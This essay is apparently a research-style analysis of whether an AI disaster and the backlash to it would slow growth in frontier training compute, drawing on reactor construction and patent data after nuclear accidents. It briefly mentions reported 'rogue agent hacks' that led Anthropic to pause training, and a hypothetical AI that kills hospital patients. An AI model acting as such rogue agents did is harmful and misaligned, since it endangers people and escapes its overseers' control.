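# When backlash stops a technology's use but not its research, and whether an AI disaster would slow the growth of training compute

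## What can be stopped, and what it means to bend a trend

Backlash against a technology is public, political or professional opposition strong enough to change what firms or governments do. Sometimes an accident sets it off, as the Chernobyl explosion did for nuclear power in several countries, but European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops grew without one. A common view is that in both cases backlash stopped the building of nuclear power stations and the planting of GM crops, while laboratories and foreign programmes carried on much as before.

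The same question is still open for artificial intelligence. Suppose there is an AI disaster, meaning an event that causes deaths or very large losses and that people widely blame on an AI system. Governments and customers might force products off the market. Would AI companies also slow the training of new models, or would they keep building stronger ones without selling them? Slower training would leave the world's strongest model weaker a few years later than it would otherwise have been. If companies only stopped sales, that model may be as strong as it would have been without the disaster, but only its developer would be using it.

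### From the bench to the market

New technologies usually begin with bench research, small-scale laboratory work that is cheap compared with a commercial project and that the public seldom sees. If the results hold up, the next stage is a pilot, which tests the technology in a costlier and more visible way. The last stage is deployment, when the technology is used outside its developer through sale, construction, planting or public release. A reactor goes from tests on fuel and materials to a prototype, and then to a commercial power station. A GM crop goes from cells in a dish and plants in a greenhouse to field trials, and then to a farmer's field.

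Opposition can affect any stage of this path. A moratorium is a suspension, by law or in practice, of approvals, construction or research. A moratorium on new crop approvals does not close laboratories, but a firm that cannot sell a crop has less reason to pay for field trials, so blocking sales can also reduce work at earlier stages.

In AI, the path starts with researchers at a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, testing ideas on small models before committing to a large one. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, described these experiments as essential before a long and expensive training run, since the money pays off only if the method is right.

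The next stage is the frontier training run, which has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). After the run, the lab can use the model internally, for example to write code or do research. Public release, the counterpart of deployment, may come later or not at all.

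Reactors and crops fit this scheme imperfectly, and one mismatch is in bench research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development with what their final training runs cost. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These figures are for spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than big runs do, so the gap in computation is probably smaller. A single small experiment may be as cheap as any bench work, but all of a lab's experiments together can cost several times as much as the run they prepare for.

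Internal use has no close parallel either. An unsold GM seed gives its breeder little beyond some field data, but an unreleased model can help build its successor. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers increasingly use AI systems this way. A ban on selling a model would not affect this use unless it also covered internal use.

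A frontier training run looks like a pilot project in its cost but more like bench research in its visibility. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million. Neighbours can see a data centre, but they cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering requests from users of an old one. The classification affects the forecast because it determines whether the relevant precedent is bench research in laboratories that kept going after a backlash, or pilot projects such as prototype reactors and field trials.

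A company can delay training a new model while it keeps selling its existing ones. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This reverses the usual story about reactors and crops, in which use stops but research continues. The delay was also voluntary, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, had reported an earlier pause of several weeks that did follow incidents.

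### Training compute and its growth

The usual way to tell whether training has slowed is to measure training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Most published trends count only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

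Labs often keep the number to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains the main public database, uses two methods, which it sets out in its documentation on *Estimation*. The preferred one counts operations from the design of the model. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Learning from the result takes about twice as many again. That gives the rule of thumb

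training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

with a further multiplication if the model goes through the text more than once. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, which it lists as the largest known, took about 5 × 10^26.

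Such estimates can be far off. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction for the figures it trusts most, and a factor of about 31 for those it labels speculative. It labels its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

The trend across many models is more certain than the estimate for any one model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 in total. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gave an earlier estimate of 4.8 a year, so the newer figure is a small revision, not evidence that growth has sped up.

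This trend follows the largest models, which are not always the best ones. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought better returns at the time. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have produced a 56-fold increase. The gap seems to have persisted at one lab at least. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post from December 2026, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. One reply pointed out that the company's largest models could still have used more, because the statement covered only "most" of them.

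So a lab can improve its models for a while without larger runs, and a disaster that held down training compute would hold down capability less. Compute is easier to track than capability, and in the long run the two have risen together.

### Delay, lower growth rate and catch-up

A trend can bend in more than one way, and the differences compound quickly at 5 times a year.

In a delay, growth stops for a time and then resumes at its old rate, from a lower level than the trend would have reached. If no lab starts a run larger than the pre-disaster record for one year after a disaster, and growth then returns to 5 times a year, training compute stays permanently one year behind the old trend, at 20% of its level. In general, a halt of *d* years leaves training compute at 5^(−*d*) of the old trend.

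If the growth rate falls, training continues, but compute drops further below the old trend every year. If growth slows from 5 times a year to 2 times, compute after *t* years is (2/5)^*t* of what it would have been. After three years it has grown 8 times instead of 125, which leaves it at about 6% of the trend. A 125-fold increase then takes seven years instead of three.

Catch-up is faster growth after a halt, which closes some or all of the gap between compute and its old trend. If compute grew tenfold each year after the one-year halt, it would return to the old trend about 3.3 years after the disaster, and the halt would have no lasting effect on it.

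The table compares the cases. Compute is set to 1 at the time of the disaster, and percentages are shares of the old trend.

| Years after the disaster | Old trend | One-year halt, then 5× a year | One-year halt, then 10× a year until back on trend | No halt, 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| 2 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 10 (40%) | 4 (16%) |
| 3 | 125 | 25 (20%) | 100 (80%) | 8 (6%) |
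| 4 | 625 | 125 (20%) | 625 (100%) | 16 (3%) |

In the first year, the halt looks much more severe. After about 21 months, the slower growth rate has left compute further below trend than the halt has, and the difference keeps growing. A moratorium that ends on schedule may therefore matter less than a permanent rise in the cost or difficulty of training. The exact shares depend on the assumed growth rate. A one-year halt leaves compute at 25% of its trend level if the trend is fourfold growth a year, and at 17% if it is sixfold, the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

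StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right about competition between labs, but the effect on the compute trend is small. One lab waiting alone might not move the frontier at all. If every frontier lab had waited six weeks and none had made up the time, training compute would have settled at about 83% of its old path, a gap too small to detect in estimates that are uncertain by a factor of three.

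How far training compute would catch up after a halt depends largely on what happens to the chips during it. World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a one-year halt stopped training but chip deliveries continued as before, a lab with a constant share of that capacity could start its first new run at 3.3 times the old scale. The old trend would have reached 5 times that scale, so the lab would immediately be at about two thirds of the trend, instead of the one fifth it would be at if its capacity had not grown.

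It might do better still by taking chips from other work. Answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, runs on much the same hardware as training, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. The top labs could also try to rent AI hardware from others, who hold a good deal of it. Something like this build-up occurred naturally, in a mild form, around GPT-5, when training runs grew slowly while construction continued. Epoch AI warned then that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

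If the backlash also stops construction, there will be no spare chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large order of chips takes about half a year to arrive, a data centre one to two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five years. Money can shorten some of these times, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But a lab that cancelled its orders in the year after a disaster could not recover the lost year just by spending more, and a twelve-month halt in construction might hold down training for longer than that. A large part of the dispute is therefore whether investors would keep paying for chips while products were off the market.

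All these comparisons assume that the old trend would have continued, which is doubtful even without a disaster. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, whose duration has increased about 1.4 times a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. Unless labs compensate by adding chips faster, growth in training compute would then drop from 5 to about 3.6 times a year.

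Against that slower baseline, a one-year halt leaves training compute at 28% of where it would have been, instead of 20%. Three years of growth at 2 times a year leave it at about 17%, instead of 6%. The slower baseline also makes it harder to tell whether a disaster caused a slowdown. If a disaster happened in early 2027 and growth then fell to 3.6 times a year, that would be the same fall that Epoch AI's figures imply without a disaster.

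## Three views of what an AI disaster would do to training

People who expect an AI disaster to cause a backlash disagree about how it would affect training. The continuation view is that governments and customers would force products off the market while the labs went on training. The starvation view is that training would slow too, because it depends on the money and practical experience that deployment brings in. The restraint view is that the backlash could restrict training directly, through law, social stigma or limits on where companies can build data centres.

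Few people who hold these views write about training compute. Most ask whether a "warning shot", a disaster that frightens people without ending civilisation, would make AI safer. Others ask whether backlash would postpone artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Their answers do not always apply to the growth of training compute.

### Products stop and training goes on

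The continuation view rests on four premises:

1. Past backlashes stopped deployment, not research.
2. A frontier training run is research in the sense that matters.
3. Labs could pay for training without new product revenue.
4. Rivals abroad would continue, so governments would not stop the labs at home.

None of the writers discussed here defends all four claims. The first two make an argument from precedent, but the view could be right without it, since AI might differ from reactors and crops in ways that favour the labs. Both of the other claims must be true, because a lab would stop training if it ran out of money or if its government ordered it to stop.

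The fourth premise has the most support, some of it from people who wish it were false. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. He thought that after tens of millions of deaths and trillions of dollars in losses, governments should at least have been able to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Public money often funded this research, and by his account only a handful of researchers cared about it, yet campaigners had achieved almost nothing. Soares expected governments to do worse with AI because it has enormous economic forces behind it and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

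Several readers disagreed. One listed threats that had led to strong government action, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and the insecure weapons of the former Soviet Union. Another, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, came away thinking policy was easy to influence. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

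That defence shows why the argument only partly supports the continuation view. Soares asked whether governments would respond well enough to make AI safe, but slowing the growth of training compute requires much less. A panicky, badly drafted ban could fail to make AI safe and still prevent large training runs for a year. One reader suggested that the labs might also slow down without any change in policy. Anthropic's pause of several weeks after incidents in 2026 was a small example.

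A more formal case for the fourth premise comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two rivals racing to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the probability that the system is safe, *D* the harm to each side if it is not, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The leader's expected payoff is

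(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

A side rushes to deploy once its payoff from leading exceeds its payoff from following. The harm appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the threshold is *V* = *I* / (*π*(1 − 2*S*)).

Suppose second place is worth nothing, deploying costs 10, and the system is 80% likely to be safe. Each side then races for any prize above 12.5, whether the harm is 100 or 200. Counting the harm, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 37.5 if the harm is 100, or above 62.5 if it is 200. In this model, a disaster that convinced both sides to expect harm of 200 instead of 100 would not slow the race, but would widen the range of prizes for which they race at an expected loss. It could also speed the race up, because a side that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has more reason to deploy first when it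 expects a failure to do more harm.

The result depends on both sides suffering the same harm. That assumption fits human extinction better than a disaster the industry survives, after which the company at fault may face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals do not. A cost that falls only on the side that deploys does not cancel out. In the example above, a private liability of 100 for an unsafe system would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan accepts that a disaster could slow the race if it were severe enough to lead to such liability or to a treaty to share the winnings. The model also covers only the decision to deploy, not spending on training, so it does not describe a lab that keeps training while holding back its products.

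In other models, governments have more reason to stop. Tan cites one from the RAND Corporation, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. The result differs partly because their players choose before the race begins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, since the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising. Its evidence includes a survey in which about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause, though it acknowledges that public concern does not necessarily change policy.

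In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation more to nuclear arms control, which has had real but incomplete effects, than to the regulation of nuclear energy. They expect advanced AI to have so much economic and military value that governments will cooperate imperfectly and have strong reasons to allow its use. But they are asking whether regulation could prevent explosive economic growth for several decades, and they think it might well cause a delay. They also think governments could enforce restrictions on training runs beyond about 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, "for some time", and that large, visible failures might scare people into action.

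Anthropic has described facing the same competitive pressure. In a statement of June 4, 2026, the company wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible. It added that without global coordination, companies and governments have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes the statement in order to criticise it. Anthropic was describing normal conditions, so its statement doesn't show what a government would do after an AI disaster killed thousands of voters.

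The second and third premises have fewer defenders. Bjarnason challenges the second directly in *'They ban products, don't they?'*, arguing that AI models are products, not scientific progress, and that governments routinely restrict harmful products such as asbestos. Supporters of the continuation view can accept most of this, since they already expect products to disappear. The asbestos example weakens their view only if lawmakers come to see a training run as the first step in manufacturing the product.

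### Without products, training starves

The main argument for the starvation view comes from the study of other technologies. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, draws lessons from three cases in which societies held back something valuable: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes, among other things, that inhibiting deployment can inhibit development over the long term, at least by slowing the fall in costs.

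The mechanism is the learning curve. For many technologies, each doubling of the total amount ever produced cuts the cost per unit by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction is 20%, ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11% of its starting level, while an industry that stops after five stays at about 33%. When opposition cancels projects, it also removes the experience that would have made later ones cheaper and safer. An immature technology is less useful and harder to trust, which reduces demand for it. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power from about 1970.

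Lost investment could slow a technology sooner than lost experience would. Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the three case studies, argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) that emerging technologies depend on hype because they often make no profit yet and need investors who believe in future sales. Even a temporary ban gives those investors reason to doubt that the sales will ever come. Venture capital can leave quickly, while skilled people leave more slowly but are harder to win back.

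Some supporters of a pause have counted on a similar effect. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, suggests that limiting advanced AI to research would end the industry's race for supremacy and slow every part of the AI revolution. On the continuation view, by contrast, research would carry on at full speed under the same restriction. The interviews show what the signatories hoped for, but they are not evidence of how labs would behave.

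AI Impacts is very unsure how well the lesson applies to AI. It notes that developers may be able to make progress toward dangerous systems "with little deployment". This is the closest any of these sources comes to defending the second and third premises of the continuation view. The line between testing and deployment is also blurry for AI. If regulators allowed the sale of systems they could verify as safe, those sales might provide the experience needed to build dangerous ones.

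The starvation view's claim about practical learning therefore looks weaker than its claim about money. Designers learn very little from a power station that nobody builds, but a lab can still learn from using an unsold model internally. It would lose the variety of problems that millions of users bring, which may matter a good deal for reliability. Without sales or new investment, however, the lab could not keep paying for training runs that cost several times more each year.

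### Backlash reaches training itself

Heninger argues that stopping a technology is more normal than people in AI tend to think. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power stations until 2023. The listener would probably expect the cause to be a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators kept tightening the rules until new reactors no longer made economic sense, and the rest of society carried on. Heninger thinks the same "boring future" is plausible for AI.

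He answers the fear that research would move abroad by arguing that innovation is hard to move. Most innovation in any one industry happens in one or a few cities that took a long time to develop, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, another country does not usually take over its work. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so he expects regulation to be better at preventing new inventions than at preventing the spread of old ones. This contradicts the continuation view's fourth premise, at least where foreign rivals are behind the frontier, but the argument is weaker if they are already close to it.

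Heninger lists some features of AI that would make it harder to stop and others that would make it easier. People can do AI research remotely, finished models can be distributed as software, and powerful AI may give whoever adopts it a large economic advantage. But only a few companies can do cutting-edge work at several stages of the supply chain, and the computing power for leading models is expensive and easy to track. He argues that a long pause would also slow the search for more efficient methods, because money and talent would go to other industries. Most of the historical pauses he examined lasted around 50 years. He says that the bans that worked took a concerted effort, and he does not claim that effective bans happen by default.

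*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also lists nuclear power, biological weapons, human cloning and human germline editing (inheritable changes to DNA) among the technologies that people have deliberately slowed, and treats a similar slowdown of AI as a real possibility. But such lists mix very different cases. A halt to frontier training would hurt some of the world's richest companies, while a taboo on cloning people costs most firms nothing.

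Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, puts more weight on stigma than on law. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) he predicts that job losses, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse will lead people to see the technology as evil and to treat those who work on it accordingly. He describes four ways this could choke development:

- AI researchers are used to prestige and have other well-paid careers open to them, so many would leave.
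- Investors would shun the companies, and a stigmatised AI unit could drag down the share price of the corporation that owns it.
- Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services would not want the association.
- Bans would become easier to pass and to enforce, since ordinary people would report violations.

Readers raised some good objections to the essay. One pointed out that its section on sex would have predicted bans on the internet and video games, and thought the expected profits from AGI gave companies too strong an incentive to continue. Another expected outrage over the misuse of existing products, but thought it would not lead to the targeted, global measures needed to slow AI development much. This is close to the continuation view, because people angry about a sex chatbot or a fake video most naturally blame the product. Miller answered that the benefits of AGI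 are speculative and that the public would stop believing in them if stigma took hold. He also said he was very uncertain whether moral instincts could work on a global scale.

A technical argument for the legal route is that training is much easier to restrain than inference (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes an international regime that would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new ones. Existing AI systems could keep running unless they were catastrophically dangerous. An AI disaster could then halt training while products stayed on sale, which is the reverse of what the continuation view expects.

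Barnett does not predict that governments will do this, and worries that they may lose the ability to. Economies could come to depend on AI, companies would lobby against restraint, and major powers might refuse to let rivals inspect sensitive sites. A halt lasting more than a few months would probably also need limits on research, because better methods keep reducing the compute required for a given capability. Estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year.

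Governments could slow training without halting it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses a yearly quota on AI chip production. This would cap the compute available for AI and slow its growth, though chipmakers who lost profits would be powerful opponents. Local refusals to host data centres might have a similar, unplanned effect.

Any of these routes requires people to blame AI. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that the default response to a disaster is confusion. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Some hospitals blame a power cut and others a faulty update, rumours of sabotage spread, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. She thinks a disaster works as a warning only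 if people already know what it would mean and what to do next.

One commenter replied that shocks do create opportunities for new policy, and that ChatGPT's release had prompted a burst of activity, though little of it lasted. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such events now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, yet almost nobody is working on what to do when one happens. If so, the first laws after a disaster may be whatever officials can draft quickly, and these could leave training unrestricted or restrict it more than anyone intended.

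### What each view predicts for compute

None of these writers forecasts training compute one or five years after a disaster. The table expresses their arguments in terms of the growth rates discussed earlier. It sets compute to 1 at the time of the disaster and takes the old trend to be fivefold growth a year. The slowdown to twofold growth a year is only illustrative.

| View | Assumed growth | After one year | After five years |
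|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 5× a year throughout | 5 (100% of trend) | 3,125 (100%) |
| Starvation | 5× in the first year, then 2× a year | 5 (100%) | 80 (3%) |
| Restraint, brief halt | None for one year, then 5× a year | 1 (20%) | 625 (20%) |
| Restraint, brief halt and slower recovery | None for one year, then 2× a year | 1 (20%) | 16 (0.5%) |
| Restraint, lasting halt | None | 1 (20%) | 1 (0.03%) |

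The continuation and starvation views would be hard to tell apart in the first year, because labs would still have the money they had raised and the chips they had ordered. Training compute might even exceed its trend temporarily if labs moved chips over from inference. If growth was going to fall to 3.6 times a year anyway, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the later gap between the two views would be smaller too, and the starvation case would end at about 10% of trend instead of 3%.

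The restraint view covers both fast and slow effects. An emergency order could stop large runs within days, but stigma would take years to drive away staff and suppliers, and until then compute would follow much the same path as in the starvation case. An international halt would probably not take effect in the first year either. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that the infrastructure for a halt could take years to build, and for that reason argues for starting before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary. Training compute would therefore stay flat in the first year only if national governments ordered it or the labs jointly decided on it.

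Heninger's AI Impacts study of "overhang" is the closest thing to a forecast for the years after a halt. Overhang is the build-up of better hardware during a pause, which would make catch-up possible. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and faster growth followed, and he found one. The land speed record stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War, then rose very quickly from 1963, when cars began to use jet engines developed for aircraft, but it did not quite return to its old trend.

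Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if it resumed at all. Temporary restrictions tend to last because the coalition that won them still exists when they come up for renewal. A ban would also slow chip progress, because AI is one of the main markets for the relevant chips, whereas racing cars were never an important market for jet engines. His search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because many graphs showed no clear trend to return to, and he names few bans that governments later lifted completely, which is the relevant situation here.

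### The facts that divide them

The oldest disagreement is over whether research survived earlier backlashes. Proponents of the continuation view consider reactors one of their best precedents, but Heninger claims that countries now building nuclear power stations still use designs from before 1970. If he is right, foreign construction continued without much new invention, and the precedent supports the starvation view instead. The answer may differ for GM crops, because a greenhouse experiment costs far less than a prototype reactor.

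Whether continuation or starvation is more likely depends mainly on who would pay for training. A lab with cash, or a parent company that earns money elsewhere, could keep training for some time with nothing new to sell. Investors would fund training only if they believed that the market would reopen or that internal use was valuable enough by itself.

The restraint view depends on someone having both the power and the will to order a stop. Chatham House (2026) proposes giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, with triggers agreed in advance and protocols for shutting models down, which suggests that most governments are not ready. Even those powers might not be enough, since a protocol for shutting down a released model would not necessarily cover a training run inside a lab.

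The backlash of 2026 offers a first, partial test, though without a disaster on the scale imagined here. In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) suggested that frontier labs were not focused on winning over hostile consumers, as one would expect if lost goodwill had not yet hurt them much. Technology companies have responded more to opposition to data centres. Platformer reports that they are offering to pay for increases in electricity rates and for the infrastructure data centres need, and are spending millions on retraining workers. If such payments are enough to get the sites built, the backlash raises the price of compute without stopping its growth. If towns refuse the money, the backlash could limit training whether or not AI products stay on sale.

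## Reactor research after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

If backlash stops only the use of a technology, reactor research should have continued after power companies stopped building reactors. Three accidents provide a test. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though it released little radiation and injured nobody. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across much of Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

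### What stopped, and when

American utilities were already giving up on reactors before Three Mile Island. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…*, calculated that about 40% of all US reactor cancellations came before 1979, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) gave the same share for cancellations from 1960 to 2010. Utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

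Utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the Three Mile Island accident, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). Of the 94 US reactors under construction in March 1979, utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. Regulators had been issuing about 11 construction permits a year since the mid-1960s, but after 1979 they issued none until 2012.

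Fukushima led to faster decisions in Germany and Japan. The German government withdrew its reactors' licence extensions three days after the accident and committed about three months later to closing every reactor by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors within about a year, although they had produced around 30% of its electricity. By February 2024, 12 were running again.

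*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) estimates how accidents affected reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Its model predicts how much reactor capacity each country began to build each year, based on the previous year's construction starts and energy consumption, lasting differences between countries, and whether an accident was still affecting the country. The estimated effect of Chernobyl is −0.82 on a logarithmic scale, or about 56% less new construction. The estimate for Three Mile Island is −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In the United States alone, however, the effect of Three Mile Island is large and lasts until the data end.

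The direction of the Chernobyl effect is more certain than its size. In most years most countries started no reactors, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure to take logarithms, and the percentage fall depends partly on that choice. When she allowed for a steady downward trend over time, the fall shrank to about 42%. To decide how long each accident's influence lasted, she tried 30,504 combinations of durations for each country and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Some of the chosen durations are implausible, as she acknowledges. For example, one implies that a little-known Swiss accident in 1969 held back Chinese reactors until 2004.

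She estimates that the Chernobyl effect ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005, and she found no negative effect in Japan. In Germany, Belgium, Canada and France, the effect lasted until the data ended in 2009, but France already had nearly all the nuclear capacity it could use.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) also finds a sharp fall after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. But it counts reactors in operation, and construction takes almost seven years on average, so the number that started up in 1987 mostly reflects decisions from around 1980. Part of the fall the paper attributes to Chernobyl therefore probably had earlier causes.

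### Patents followed construction

The most direct evidence on research comes from *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies* (Berthélemy, 2012), which counts 7,999 patent applications for reactor technology in twelve OECD countries between 1974 and 2008. It includes only the first application for each invention to avoid double counting.

Patent applications peaked at 371 in 1984 and fell to 82 in 2005, a drop of 78%, while patenting in fields such as electronics and pharmaceuticals was rising. Public spending on reactor research in the same countries fell from nearly $2 billion in 1985 to $300 million in 2003. Both had recovered a little by 2008, when applications were 40% above their 2005 low and spending was 63% above its 2003 low.

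The peak came five years after US regulators issued their last construction permit for decades, so reactor research continued for a while after the American halt began. Berthélemy suggests that construction elsewhere made up for the decline in the twelve countries during those years. Patenting fell when construction slowed both in those countries and in the rest of the world.

To separate the possible causes, he estimated how patenting in each country changed with several other quantities. Leaving out the safety variables and the controls, his model has the form

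expected patents ∝ *H*^0.059 × *F*^0.122 × *C*^(−0.056) × *R*^0.072 × *K*^0.423.

*H* is the reactor capacity that a country starts building at home, *F* is the same for the rest of the world, and *C* is the capacity that the country cancels during construction. *R* is public spending on reactor research, and *K* is the stock of earlier patents, with older ones counting for less. The exponents are elasticities, so a 1% rise in *F* goes with about 0.122% more patents. Doubling *F* multiplies patents by 2^0.122, or about 1.09. The table gives the result of doubling each quantity while the others stay the same.

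| Quantity doubled | Elasticity | Change in patents |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts at home | 0.059 | +4% |
| Construction starts abroad | 0.122 | +9% |
| Cancellations at home | −0.056 | −4% |
| Public reactor research | 0.072 | +5% |
| Stock of earlier patents | 0.423 | +34% |

These effects look small partly because they describe a doubling or halving, and a halt is a much bigger change. Berthélemy measured capacity in megawatts and, like Csereklyei, added one to every figure. In his model, a country loses about a third of its patents if it goes from starting one 1,000-megawatt reactor a year to starting none, and about the same share if it goes from no cancellations to cancelling one such reactor. These larger figures depend heavily on the form of the equation, but they are closer to what happened in the United States than the effects of a doubling are.

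The model relates patents in one year to construction that starts four years later, assuming that companies can see orders coming. Inventors are therefore responding to expected sales, which is the mechanism behind the starvation view. Earlier patents have a large effect on later patenting, so a decline leads to further decline because inventors have less to build on. If the stock of patents has time to adjust fully, doubling construction abroad raises patenting by about 16% instead of 9%.

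The estimate for foreign construction is weaker than it looks because the model removes anything that affects all twelve countries in the same year. Within a single year, the foreign total differs between countries only by what each builds at home, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect. For the same reason, the model cannot show how much of the overall 78% fall came from any one cause. The fall in public research spending would directly account for a drop of only about 13%.

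The estimated effect of cancellations on patenting comes largely from the United States, which had 41 of the 51 cancelled reactors. Berthélemy treats cancellations as political decisions that followed the accidents, but utilities also cancelled reactors because they no longer needed the electricity, so the estimate is better read as the effect of losing expected sales for any reason. The effect is also weaker when he gives more weight to frequently cited patents, so the cancellations may have reduced important inventions less than they reduced patents overall.

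Patents are an imperfect record of research because companies keep some inventions secret. The study also leaves out work in Russia and China. It excludes fast breeder reactors, which can produce more nuclear fuel than they use, because public laboratories did most of that research.

### A United States without the accident

Poberejsky and Gex use a method called synthetic control to try to estimate how the Three Mile Island accident affected the number of reactors in the United States. They combine other countries into an artificial United States, weighting each country so that the combined reactor count matches the American count as closely as possible before 1979. The artificial country's count after 1979 is their estimate of how many reactors the United States would have had without the accident. By 2020 the artificial country had 284 reactors and the real one had 96, a gap of 188.
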